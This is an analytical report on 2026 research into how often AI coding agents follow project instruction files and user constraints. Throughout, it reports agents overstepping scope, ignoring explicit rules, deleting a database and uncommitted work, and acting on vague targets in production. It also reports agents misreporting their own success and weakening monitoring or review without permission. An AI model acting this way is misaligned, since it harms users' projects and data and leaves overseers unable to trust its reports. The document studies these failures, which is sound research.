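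### Comparing the results

The three experiments differ in their models, in whether the rule was in context, and in who or what judged the result:

| Experiment | Models | Was the rule in context? | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues, link to the rules | GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.5 | Rarely | Programs | 52–64% of rules kept |
| Dang and colleagues, rules in a file | The same | Usually | Programs | 57–71% of rules kept |
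| Yang and colleagues, rule quoted | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Yes | Programs and a model judge | 0–92%, depending on rule and agent |
| Dhuri, rules file | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a DeepSeek model | Yes | Hidden tests | 68–98% of tests passed |

Dhuri tested the newest models, but his main score measures whether the code did what the task required, not how many rules the agent kept. SWE-CC mostly tested smaller or cheaper models, and the study of contribution rules tested models that now have successors. None of the three experiments shows how often Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra keeps ordinary project rules.

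Newer agents may do better on at least one common rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex often skipped the checks that projects required, while Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the tests before reporting in all 288 of their steps in Dhuri's experiment. The difference could come from the tasks as much as from the models, because Dhuri's applications were tiny and his tasks asked for new tests, which made running them obvious.

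The SWE-CC setting closest to a programmer's use of an instruction file puts the rules in a local file, although those rules come from long contributor guides. The highest compliance rate for any kind of rule in that setting was 90.1%, for commit conventions. Even an agent that followed every kind of rule at that rate would complete only about 12% of sessions with 20 applicable rules without a violation, assuming violations are independent.

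## Experiments on why a rule is kept or broken

Programmers who complain that an agent broke a rule are usually told that they wrote the rule badly, which is sometimes true. According to Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, Anthropic acknowledged in a 9 October 2026 report on unintended actions by its models that clearer instructions could have prevented some of them. But the same report describes a case in which the instructions left little to clarify. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form and stop before submitting it. It submitted the form anyway, apparently because it expected another confirmation page.

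Sharma (2026), in *CONTEXTCOV*, a paper on enforcing project rules, separates instructions that are missing or too vague to act on from clear instructions that the agent breaks anyway. Rewriting can fix a vague instruction, but a clear one that the agent breaks needs a different fix. Experiments can help tell the two problems apart because a researcher can keep the rule the same and change only the surrounding file, the model or the harness.

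### Short files and well-placed rules

McMillan used his rule requiring a comment at the start of every function to test common advice about instruction files. He varied the length of the file, the position of the rule, the number of instruction files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule by banning such comments inside functions. He ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, 50 in each condition.

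These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the main test project:

| What varied | Functions with the required comment |
|---|---|
| File of 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Rule at five positions, from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| CLAUDE.md alone, with AGENTS.md, with two more files in subdirectories | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Second file without or with a contradicting rule | 63.7%, 64.1% |

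After correcting for the number of comparisons, McMillan couldn't distinguish any of these differences from chance. For file length and contradictions, he also found evidence that the effect is small or absent. The data fit "no effect" better than the alternative he specified, by a factor of about ten for length and about nineteen for contradictions.

The results therefore don't support the advice to keep files short within this range, which includes Anthropic's recommended limit of 200 lines. The shortest file had the lowest compliance, but the margin of error was about 6 points, so the 500-line file could be anywhere from 2 points worse than the 25-line file to 10 points better. Files longer than those tested might still reduce compliance, and so might files whose rules compete with each other. McMillan measured compliance with only one rule, whereas Harada and colleagues found that rules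 about the same output interfere with one another.

The effect of placement is less settled. McMillan concludes that the experiment rules out effects larger than about 6 points, but that figure is only the margin of error. Measured compliance was 5.9 points lower at the bottom of the file than at the top, so the true difference could be larger than 6 points. In his simulations, the experiment almost always detected a 10-point effect of placement, but it detected a 10-point effect of length only 70% of the time. Putting an important rule at the top takes no extra work and may help a little.

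McMillan didn't vary the wording of the rule, so the experiment can't show how much better wording would help. But it is hard to see what the user could have clarified. Even with the rule near the top of a single file, about a third of the functions lacked the comment.

McMillan also got different results from the same file by changing the model or the project. Claude Opus 4.6 included the comment in 54.9% of functions, 12.8 points below Sonnet 4.6. On a second, larger project, Sonnet 4.6 included it in 56.7%. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0% when it wrote code, but it needed a newer version of Claude Code with different reasoning settings, so the improvement may not come from the model. A user who had recently edited the file might well credit the edit for better results that followed a switch to Opus 4.7.

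### Compliance within a session

The largest effect McMillan measured, which he hadn't planned to test, was that the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each function the agent wrote. (The odds are the chance of keeping the rule divided by the chance of breaking it.) If an agent had an 80% chance of including the comment in its first function, a steady decline at that rate would reduce that to 64% by the fifteenth.

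How much compliance fell depended on the task. When the task was to add a login system, compliance showed no overall trend. When it was to build an analytics dashboard, the odds of compliance fell by 17% with each additional function. In the dashboard's component files, compliance fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, but it stayed high in page and layout files.

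About two-thirds of sessions had at least one omission, and in those sessions the first typically came at the fourth function. Afterwards, the agent still included the comment 55% of the time, so it doesn't seem to have gradually lost the rule for good. The rule evidently still had an effect, but not a dependable one. McMillan found the same downward direction with Opus 4.6 and on the second project, but he noticed the pattern while inspecting the data, so it needs an independent test. He suggests, but didn't try, hooks that repeat the rule during a session.

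Getting the agent to acknowledge a rule is not much of a safeguard either. Claude explicitly acknowledged the instruction in 112 of 1,150 sessions, and compliance was 72.0% in those sessions and 62.8% in the rest. The difference could come from the tasks in which Claude tended to mention the rule, rather than from the acknowledgement itself. Claude still broke the rule in more than a quarter of functions after acknowledging it, much as chrispicht describes in issue 27032.

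### Steps in the wrong order

Besides simple requirements such as a comment in every function, developers give agents instructions about how to carry out a task, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it and reporting which commands they ran. Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, tested such constraints on 358 coding tasks, averaging about eight constraints per task. The constraints were in the request itself, so the agent didn't have to find them in a separate file. Language models generated them from categories the researchers drew from real developers' instructions.

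Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, an open-source harness, did best, meeting 70.1% of the constraints and passing every check on 19.0% of tasks. Five engineers reviewed the constraints from 50 of the tasks and judged 94% of them feasible, so impossible constraints can explain only a minority of the failures.

Infeasible constraints could, however, greatly affect the 19.0%. If 6% of constraints were infeasible and spread evenly across tasks, about 39% of tasks would contain at least one. The strict score also counts a constraint as failed even when the user said to sacrifice it for a more important one. The 70.1% is a better guide to how often the agent did what it was told.

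Some constraints were linked, and the links made a difference:

| Link between constraints | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Keep the public interface unchanged even if the fix is less tidy | 64.0% |
| Both required | Add a regression test and run the linter | 58.1% |
| Fixed order | Reproduce the bug, then change the code | 46.7% |

The examples are illustrations, not quotations from the benchmark. A fixed order is harder partly by definition, because the agent must meet both constraints in the right sequence. A model judge decided many of these cases, and it agreed with human reviewers least often on order and priority. It sometimes accepted steps in the wrong order, so the true success rate may be lower than reported.

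Agents also met some kinds of constraints more often than others. Across seven of the nine models that Zhu and colleagues tested in both harnesses, agents met 72.4% of constraints on dependencies, 66.6% on which parts of the code to change, 50.1% on workflow, and 41.0% on reporting. An agent can satisfy "add no new dependencies" by leaving the dependencies alone, but reporting every command it ran takes an extra step after the main work.

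### Why agents missed the constraints

Zhu and colleagues also used a model to assign a cause to each of 20,726 failures:

| Assigned cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent didn't notice the constraint | 38.2% |
| It noticed but gave the constraint lower priority | 21.9% |
| It followed the constraint only in part | 14.5% |
| It misunderstood | 13.3% |
| The harness interfered | 6.9% |
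| The task was beyond its ability | 5.2% |

If users' wording were the main problem, misunderstanding should have a larger share. But these labels are weak evidence about causes, because the model inferred them from the text of the constraint and the judge's reasoning. An agent that never registered a constraint can leave the same record as one that registered it but did something else, so distinguishing the first two rows is largely guesswork.

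The share assigned to the harness is probably misleading too. Zhu and colleagues ran most of their models in both Cline and OpenCode, another open-source harness, with the same tasks and constraints. GPT-5.4-Mini passed 58.5% of all checks in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better in Cline, where it passed 49.0% of checks, compared with 38.5% in OpenCode. Switching it from OpenCode to Cline therefore removed about 17% of its failures.

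Zhu and colleagues point out that a harness can affect whether a model notices a constraint, and that the resulting failure would count as "not noticed". They tested each combination once and didn't check the differences for statistical significance, but a 27.7-point gap is unlikely to be noise alone. Neither harness was better for every model. If one user finds that a model ignores instructions and a colleague finds that the same model follows them, they may be using different products.

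### When the user doesn't state the boundary

A user can also be at fault for not saying what is off limits. Claude Code's rate of overreach rose from 0% to 17.1% when Qu and colleagues removed a block headed "Scope of consent", which told the agent what it was authorised to do. Playtech incorrectly describes this block as a single sentence about consent.

Those two figures come from 76 scenarios, and the model inside Claude Code was Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6, not a Claude model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, overreach rose from 3 scenarios (3.9%) to 12 (15.8%). The effect is still large, and on this evidence users should state the boundary whenever they can.

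Stating the scope made less difference in the larger part of the experiment, where Qu and colleagues used 500 scenarios and also varied the style of the prompt, the number of files and other details. With GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, overreach was 14.4% when the scenario gave no boundary, 12.2% when a project file hinted at one, and about 11.8% when the prompt named what was out of scope. The 2.6-point difference between the first and last of these could easily be due to chance. Qu and colleagues explain that they had selected the first 76 scenarios by hand, and that these were especially sensitive to whether the scope was stated.

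So an explicit boundary can matter a lot in some situations but little on average. When an agent crosses a boundary that the prompt named, the user can't fairly be blamed for leaving it out. The rates are probably somewhat too high, because human reviewers agreed with only about three-quarters of the automatic findings of overreach in a sample of 50 runs. Adjusting for this lowers the 11.8% to roughly 9% of scenarios.

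The choice of harness mattered more consistently. Qu and colleagues found the same gap between products with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and with the other two models they tested in every product. With those two, overreach was 0.2% and 4.5% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues, and between 6.6% and 13.5% in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. OpenHands also completed 74.8% of tasks, slightly more than any of the others, so stopping to ask didn't leave more work unfinished. That figure excludes a few runs that timed out, but too few to change the comparison much.

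Users may not mind all of this overreach equally. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks and created unrequested test or draft scripts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. A leftover script is a nuisance, but a change to an unrelated file may break something. The scoring guide in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* has separate scores for how far the agent exceeded its authority and how much harm that could do.

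### When the request is incomplete

Users are most plausibly at fault when their request doesn't identify what the agent should act on. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,208 requests for routine operations work, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, with 32 versions for each of 69 tasks. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or reach a shared production system. The correct action was the same in every version of a task. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or done more than necessary.

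Agents crossed at least one boundary in 27.0 to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives the range as 55.8 to 67.8% of runs, and Playtech repeats this, but those percentages exclude the many runs in which the agent stopped without changing anything.

Vague targets caused by far the largest drop in the agents' accuracy. The share of actions that were correct and stayed within bounds fell from 67.9% when the request named the exact target to 8.6% when it used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one". With these vague phrases, 75.1% of actions affected the wrong object. Making the intended action vague had a smaller effect, with correct actions falling from 50.9% to 29.4%.

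When a user writes "delete the old one", the agent can ask which one is meant. How often agents asked depended on the product. When the target was vaguest, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code acted anyway in 36.4% of runs, and DeepSeek V4 in OpenCode did so in 81.3%. Across all the requests, OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness and 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect the rate was higher in Codex because it gives the model an explicit way to ask, but they didn't test that explanation.

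The agents were about as likely to act when a mistake would have reached a shared production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). A human colleague given the same vague request would probably be much more hesitant to act on the production system.

Naming the exact target didn't prevent overreach either. With those requests, 32.1% of actions still went wrong in some way, usually by going beyond what the task required. Some of the requests were vague about the action, and the paper doesn't give a separate rate for the fully explicit ones, so part of the 32.1% may be due to the user's wording. Most of the models were also small, and the agents ran without asking for approval.

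Ji and colleagues present the deletion of PocketOS's database as a real example of an incomplete instruction. They say the user meant the agent to work only on a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, but the instruction didn't enforce that limit. Muller, by contrast, writes that explicit instructions prohibited destructive actions. Both accounts can be true if the task didn't state its scope but a standing rule forbade the deletion. In that case, better wording of the task might have helped, but the agent would still have broken the rule.

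The guide in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* sensibly divides the blame between user and agent by judging the agent against the scope that a reasonable user would think they had authorised. By that standard, an agent that resolves an ambiguity with an unjustified assumption and doesn't tell the user has overreached, even though the user caused the ambiguity. Blame for the clash between rule and task in Dhuri's experiment should be divided similarly, since the author of the file created the conflict and the agent could have asked about it.

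### Turning rules into checks

If a model doesn't reliably follow a clear rule, the harness can check the result. Sharma built ContextCov, which uses language models to turn the rules in an instruction file into small programs. Some of these programs block forbidden commands before they run, and others examine the code for banned patterns or connections between parts of a project that should stay separate. When a check fails, the agent receives a message that identifies the rule and the violation, and it can try again.

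Sharma tested the system on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 open-source projects, with GPT-5.2 as the model and OpenCode as the harness. Because the tasks predate instruction files, a language model wrote an AGENTS.md for each project from the project's existing documentation and settings. When the agent had only this file, 67.0% of tasks ended with no violation. When it also received up to five rounds of feedback from the checks, 88.3% did. The share of bugs fixed also rose slightly, from 53.0% to 57.3%.

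The comparison favours ContextCov because the same checks that gave the agent feedback also decided what counted as a violation. Those checks also raise false alarms. When people reviewed a sample of 384 violations that the checks had found in the projects' existing code, they confirmed only 83%. A separate model that reviewed the finished patches found little difference, rating 30.1% of ContextCov's patches clean and 29.2% of those from the file alone. That model may have objected to things the checks don't cover, as Sharma argues. The 88.3% still shows that an agent will usually correct a specific violation once a check points it out, but it doesn't show that the agent keeps 88.3% of a project's rules.

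Sharma also tried feedback from a language model that reviewed each patch. With this feedback, 50.3% of tasks ended with no violation, fewer than with no feedback. But the paper reports the same result, 151 clean patches and an average of 1.01 violations, for the reviewing model's own evaluation of those patches. Two different evaluations would be unlikely to match exactly, so the 50.3% may not be comparable with the other two figures.

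Together, the experiments show that badly written instructions are a poor general explanation for broken rules. Users can prevent many mistakes by naming the exact target and limits of a task, but they probably gain little by shortening or rearranging an instruction file of ordinary length. When an agent has a clear rule in its context, whether it follows the rule depends heavily on the model, the harness and the task. Users may be able to choose the model and harness, but they can't tell from the instruction file how reliable the combination will be.

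A check adds reliability because it doesn't depend on the model noticing the rule. A check on a destructive action, such as deleting a database, has to run before the action. Checks also make good wording more important. ContextCov deliberately interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm", a rule about which tool installs software packages, blocks three competing tools throughout the project, even if the author meant only one directory. A model might have guessed what the author meant, but the check enforces the strict interpretation until somebody rewrites the rule. For a rule such as "prefer the simpler design", ContextCov has to rely on another model's opinion, which it treats only as a warning.

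## Rule-keeping measured in real commits

Voria and colleagues examined work that agents had already done on real projects, whereas in the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tasks and often the rules. They compared 6,541 commits that agents made in 268 public GitHub repositories with the 621 versions of the projects' instruction files in force at the time. On average, agents kept a rule in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied.

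Language models did most of the extraction and wrote all of the checks behind that figure, so its accuracy depends on both steps.

### How a written rule became a percentage

The instruction files came from *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), which collected files for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot from repositories with at least five stars. The commits came from AIDev, a dataset of agents' contributions introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025). Voria and colleagues linked each commit to the version of the file in force at the time, so a commit isn't judged by rules added later.

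A small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, first extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. It then kept those that were explicit (stated directly), actionable (a concrete thing for the agent to do) and observable (possible to check from the files a commit changes). One of the paper's examples, a rule that method names must use camelCase, as in `getTotal` rather than `get_total`, meets all three criteria. "Run the linter" is explicit and actionable but not observable, because the finished files don't show whether the agent ran it.

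This left 6,552 instructions, which is probably an overcount. When a researcher checked 84 of the files by hand, only 27.7% of the genuine instructions met all three criteria, compared with 44.0% of the full set when the model classified them.

For each remaining instruction, the model had also described what to check. For the camelCase rule, the check was whether every method name added or changed in the commit matched the camelCase pattern. A second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, used this description to write ten candidate scripts and ten tests. Each test was a pair of invented commits, one that followed the rule and one that broke it. Voria and colleagues accepted a script if it passed at least two of the ten tests and another script passed at least 60% of the same ones. That is a low bar, but in their pilot, scripts almost never agreed exactly. They obtained an accepted script for 4,123 instructions.

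They then looked for commits that each rule applied to. If the tests for the camelCase rule contained TypeScript files, the rule applied to every commit that changed a TypeScript file, but not to one that changed only a configuration file in another format. About half of the rules with a script applied to no commits. That left 2,053 rules, or 13.8% of the instructions first extracted.

Finally, each rule's script checked whether every applicable commit kept or broke the rule. If the camelCase rule had four applicable commits and three passed, its compliance rate was 75%. The 59.8% is the average of these rates, so a rule with one applicable commit counts as much as a rule with a hundred.

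### Always kept or never kept

Few rules had a compliance rate near the average. Agents followed 54.4% of the rules in every applicable commit, so the median rate was 100%. They never followed another 37.3%, and followed the remaining 8.3% in only some commits.

The small number of commits per rule explains only part of this split. The median rule had three applicable commits, and 540 rules had only one, which meant their rate had to be 0% or 100%. But among rules with at least five applicable commits, 86.2% were still always or never kept. If agents had kept every rule with the same 60% probability on each commit, independently, fewer than 9% of those rules would have been always or never kept.

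Compliance also varied between kinds of rule. These are the results for six of the 18 categories:

| Kind of rule | Rules checked | Average compliance | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and running the software | 62 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |

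Most of these differences are uncertain. In the full sample, rules about the development process, such as how to format commit messages, were followed significantly less well than three other kinds. None of those three differences remained significant when Voria and colleagues dropped rules with fewer than three applicable commits, although that left only 14 process rules. Only the difference between rules on implementation details and rules on testing remained significant throughout.

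Copilot kept rules at an average rate of 66.0%, Claude Code at 52.2% and Codex at 51.2%. Copilot's lead over Claude Code held under the stricter thresholds, but its lead over Codex didn't. Even the lead over Claude Code is small. If one picks a Copilot rule and a Claude Code rule at random, the chance that the Copilot rule has the higher rate is only 15 percentage points greater than the chance that the Claude Code rule does. The comparison also doesn't adjust for differences between the rules in each agent's files, so Copilot's rules may have been easier.

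Even the differences that survived may be less certain than the tests suggest. Any edit to an instruction file created a new version, and the model extracted the rules from each version separately. A rule that stayed in a file through several edits therefore seems to count as several rules, which the tests treat as independent.

### Errors in both directions

One of the researchers reviewed 94 of the accepted scripts and found that only 67, or 71.3%, correctly implemented their rule. The most common fault was treating an example in the instruction file as a requirement. For instance, if the file illustrated the camelCase rule with `getTotal`, a script might require a method with exactly that name and so mark compliant commits as violations.

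Other errors make agents look better. When given a commit with no relevant files, 62.3% of the accepted scripts marked the rule as kept. The test for whether a rule applies should remove most such commits, but it checks only the file type. A commit that changes one number in a TypeScript file, and no method names, can therefore count as keeping the camelCase rule.

In their discussion, Voria and colleagues call the reported level of non-compliance "a floor, not a ceiling". That would be right if all the errors made the agents look more compliant than they were. Elsewhere they acknowledge that overly strict scripts do the opposite and that they can't quantify the net effect.

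If 28.7% of the scripts behind the final result were faulty, as in the sample, the average for the correctly measured rules could be anywhere from roughly 44% to 84%. It would be 44% if every faulty script had always reported compliance, and 84% if every one had always reported a violation. The true figure is unlikely to be at either end, but the 59.8% isn't precise enough to support a claim that agents keep "about six in ten" rules.

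Faulty scripts can also make rules appear to be always or never kept, because a script with a fixed error will often produce the same wrong result on every commit. Of the 94 scripts reviewed, 28.7% were faulty. If the same share of all scripts were faulty and reported only violations, they would account for 28.7 of the 37.3 percentage points of never-kept rules. Because the sample was small, the true share could be as high as 39%, enough to account for all the never-kept rules in the worst case. That is implausible because some of the faults made scripts more lenient, but some of the never-kept rules were surely ones that the scripts didn't check properly.

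### Violations older than the rule

The scripts also had trouble distinguishing an agent's work from existing code. They received the full text of each changed file before and after the commit, but no list of changed lines. Voria and colleagues say they judged such rules on the file's final state. If a file already contained a method called `get_total`, an agent that edited another part of it could fail the camelCase check.

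*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) found that violations older than the rule itself are common for at least one kind of rule. The study checked 184 rules about which parts of a project may import code from which others, or from an outside library. In 33 cases (18%), the code already broke the rule on the day the rule was written. In 26 of those, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file. One project prohibited a standard Go library in its business code, which already imported that library 107 times. Nearly all the rules that started out broken were still broken at the end of the study.

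Some of these rules describe an unfinished migration, so an agent sees a prohibition in the instruction file and dozens of counterexamples in the code. Ghimire and Damian suggest writing down the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change.

New violations were rare. Ghimire and Damian examined 7,480 later commits that changed code covered by the rules and confirmed that 14 of them added a forbidden import. Of the 1,728 commits that showed signs of an agent's help, 5 added one (0.29%), compared with 9 of the other 5,752 (0.16%). With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

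Most commits to the covered code probably gave the agent no reason to import anything forbidden, so the 0.29% doesn't mean that agents kept these rules 99.7% of the time they had a reason to break them. But it does show how much the measured rate depends on whether a researcher counts what a commit added or what the file contains afterwards. Voria and colleagues' low figure for architecture rules may partly reflect old code that the agents left alone.

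### Why 59.8% is not a per-session rate

Most rules were always or never kept, so whether a session has a violation depends mainly on whether one of the never-kept rules applies to it. It therefore makes no sense to treat the 59.8% as the chance that an agent keeps each rule and multiply it across a session. With 20 applicable rules and independent failures, that calculation would leave only one session in about 29,000 free of violations.

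One session can produce several commits or none. If an agent breaks a rule and then corrects the code when the user objects, the commit may show no violation. If the user abandons the session, there may be no commit to check.

Many rules also leave no trace in a commit. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, 85.4% of repositories with instruction files have rules about workflow. Voria and colleagues had to exclude those that can't be checked from the files, the commit message or the branch name, which removes rules such as "never commit without asking" and chrispicht's rule about parallel agents. Dang and colleagues point out that inspecting only the finished patch misses violations that show in the agent's actions.

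Li and colleagues found Claude Code's contributions by searching for the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude", which may distort the result for rules that tell Claude not to credit itself. If Claude obeyed such a rule, its contribution would normally be missing from the data, and only contributions that broke the rule would appear.

An agent's compliance may also have nothing to do with the instruction file. For example, an agent may use camelCase in a TypeScript project without being told to. Voria and colleagues couldn't observe what the agents would have done without a given rule.

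The agents are also old. The first version of the AIDev dataset ends on 22 June 2025, and *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes an expanded version that ends on 1 August 2025. Voria and colleagues don't date their commits, but most were probably made by mid-2025, more than a year before Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came out.

### What persistent failures would look like to users

The exact shares are doubtful, but the always-or-never pattern would explain a good deal about the dispute if even a small part of it is real. If 1,000 users each have 20 rules that apply in every session, and each user works through ten sessions, agents have 200,000 occasions to keep or break a rule. At an average failure rate of 1%, they break a rule about 2,000 times.

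These violations are spread over most users if failures are independent. If agents never keep 1% of rules and always keep the rest, the violations all fall on the same 18% of users, and the other 82% never see one:

| | Independent failures | 1% of rules never kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a violation | 18% | 18% |
| Users who see a violation within ten sessions | 87% | 18% |
| Users who see one in every session | Almost none | 18% |
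| Average number of violations per affected user | 2.3 | 11 |

In the second case, one user could truthfully say that the agent follows every rule, and another that it breaks one every time. More experience wouldn't settle their disagreement, because with persistent failures the share of users who had seen a violation would still be 18% after 50 sessions. If failures were independent, almost every user would have seen one by then.

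The 1% is only an illustration. If agents never kept 37.3% of rules, and those rules were spread at random across projects, practically every user with 20 applicable rules would have at least one that the agent always broke. Either the share of never-kept rules is much lower than Voria and colleagues measured, or those rules cluster in certain projects, or many users don't notice when agents break them.

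The experiments suggest that real agents break some rules every time and others only sometimes. When Yang and colleagues left agents to find a project's rules for themselves, no agent refused to contribute to a project that banned AI work, and none left a required step to a person. But Claude often went back to following McMillan's rule about comments after an omission. Users will rewrite or remove some of the rules that agents break every time, or replace them with hooks. The share of users who see a violation in every session should therefore fall over time, even if the model doesn't improve.

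## Violations in recorded working sessions

Commits show only the result of an agent's work. The log of a working session also contains the user's messages, the agent's replies and the commands it ran, so it can show that an agent committed without asking or launched sub-agents without permission. But a log doesn't mark which actions broke an instruction. To find them, researchers have either looked for places where the user objected or asked a language model to judge the session.

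### Failures that developers objected to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, dated September 2024 to April 2026. The developers had logged the sessions with SpecStory or Entire.io and made the logs public.

GPT-5.4 read each session and recorded episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. An episode counted only if the developer then corrected the agent or otherwise pushed back. The same model then checked whether the quoted messages supported each record and kept 16,118 of the 29,896 records. Two people read 200 of the kept records and judged 93% genuine.

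The most common failure was breaking an explicit constraint, which happened in 38.33% of episodes. Agents misread the developer's intent in 26.95% and misreported their own work in 22.58%. (An episode can involve more than one kind of failure.)

The 38.33% is the share of failures, not sessions, in which agents broke constraints. It comes to about 6,180 episodes, or 0.30 per session, so at most 30% of sessions contained a recorded episode, and fewer if some sessions had several. The paper's figures also work out to about three such episodes per 100 developer messages.

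Many of the broken constraints concerned how the agent should work. Agents asked for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the approval the developer required. One developer wanted to allow empty values in a single database column, and the agent expanded this small change into a full migration.

The category is somewhat wider than its name suggests, since the paper's main example is closer to overreach than to breaking a stated rule. A developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password. The agent repeatedly changed the configuration of the service that held the user accounts, and the developer complained that this had destroyed user data. The description cites no instruction against replacing the accounts, only a constraint that "should have been inferred once user data loss became visible".

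Tang and colleagues attribute 73.68% of the broken constraints to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. But this is the default label for cases that fit no more specific cause. The causes GPT-5.4 assigned also matched the experts' in only 72 of 100 sampled records.

The count leaves out violations that the developer never mentioned. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who corrects a factual error but doesn't notice that the AI has dropped one of their requirements. In Tang and colleagues' second pass, about 39% of the rejected records, or some 5,300, were rejected because the developer had shown no objection. Many of these probably reflect GPT-5.4's own standards for agent behavior, but others may be violations that developers missed or tolerated.

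Violations are especially easy to miss when the agent misreports them. In about one in six of the violations, the agent gave an inaccurate report, such as saying it had met a condition when it hadn't, and that includes only the cases the developer discovered. Violations of rules in an instruction file are probably undercounted too, because the method compares the agent's work with the developer's messages. A broken rule in CLAUDE.md would presumably count only if the developer brought it up.

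### Code editors and the command line

Some agents, such as Cursor, work mainly inside a code editor, while others, such as Claude Code, work mainly from the command line. Broken constraints made up a much larger share of failures on the command line, and Tang and colleagues conclude that those sessions are more prone to them. The comparison looks different per message:

| | Code editors | Command line |
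|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12,231 | 8,343 |
| Failures per 100 developer messages | 13.2 | 5.1 |
| Share of failures with a broken constraint | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Broken constraints per 100 messages | about 4.3 | about 2.5 |
| Broken constraints per session | about 0.28 | about 0.34 |

The last two rows are calculated from the paper's figures. Command-line sessions have a slightly higher rate per session because they are longer, with a median of five developer messages compared with three. Agents in editors broke constraints more often per message. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so the table can't show what would happen if a developer switched from one setting to the other.

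Damage spread further on the command line, where 39% of damaging episodes affected the wider project or an outside system, compared with 14% in editors. For example, an agent might commit work to the wrong branch or deploy the wrong page to a live website.

### How much harm the failures did

In 90.50% of all episodes, the only harm was extra work for the developer or a loss of their trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of the 11, an agent finalised a release without confirmation. In another, an agent rewrote a project's git history and deleted uncommitted work.

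These figures are less certain than they look. GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64% of the sample, its worst result on any measure. Tang and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat the analysis on 500 sessions, and the two models often disagreed about whether a failure had caused reversible damage or only wasted effort. Both models found damage that was hard to reverse in fewer than 2% of episodes, which supports the conclusion that it is rare. However, 2% of the full set would be about 320 episodes, far more than 11.

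Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* shows how much the count of serious cases depends on the definition. Transluce judged 8,600 sessions from its own work and from SWE-chat, the public collection of Entire.io logs that Tang and colleagues also used. It used Claude Opus 5 to look for two behaviours and GPT-5.6 Sol to challenge every case that Opus 5 marked as severe. Among the SWE-chat sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of the agent weakening monitoring or review without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe misrepresentation of success.

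Tang and colleagues' 11 episodes, by comparison, make up about 0.05% of their sessions. Transluce counted flagrant behaviour as severe even if it did little damage and the user didn't object. Developers will learn more from Transluce's approach if they want to know how often an agent merges code without authorisation, and more from the 11 episodes if they worry mainly about lost data.

Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, 91.49% needed an objection from the developer and 2.99% ended with the agent correcting itself. The method largely guarantees a low rate of self-correction, because the study would usually not have counted an episode if the agent fixed its mistake before the developer said anything.

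### Why pushback is not the same as violation

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, describe the Entire.io collection itself. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories and 589 users. In Claude Code sessions, which make up 69% of the total, users pushed back after 45.7% of turns, a turn being one message from the user and the agent's response. They interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, which brings the total to 50.2%. (The figure of 41% that Tang and colleagues quote comes from the first version, released in April.)

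Pushback covers much more than violations, so its frequency doesn't show that agents break instructions half the time. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, sorted users' messages into corrections, rejections, reports of failure and messages that weren't pushback. Its prompt gives "on second thought, skip the tests" as an example of a correction, although the user has only changed their mind. Another example, "I get a 404 now", reports a bug that an agent could introduce while following every instruction it had.

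The labels are also rough. On 100 messages that people had labelled, Qwen3.5-9B correctly distinguished pushback from other messages 79% of the time. Baumann and colleagues chose it over the most accurate model, which scored 83%, because it cost far less. If 21% of the labels are wrong, the true pushback rate could in principle be anywhere from about 25 to 67%.

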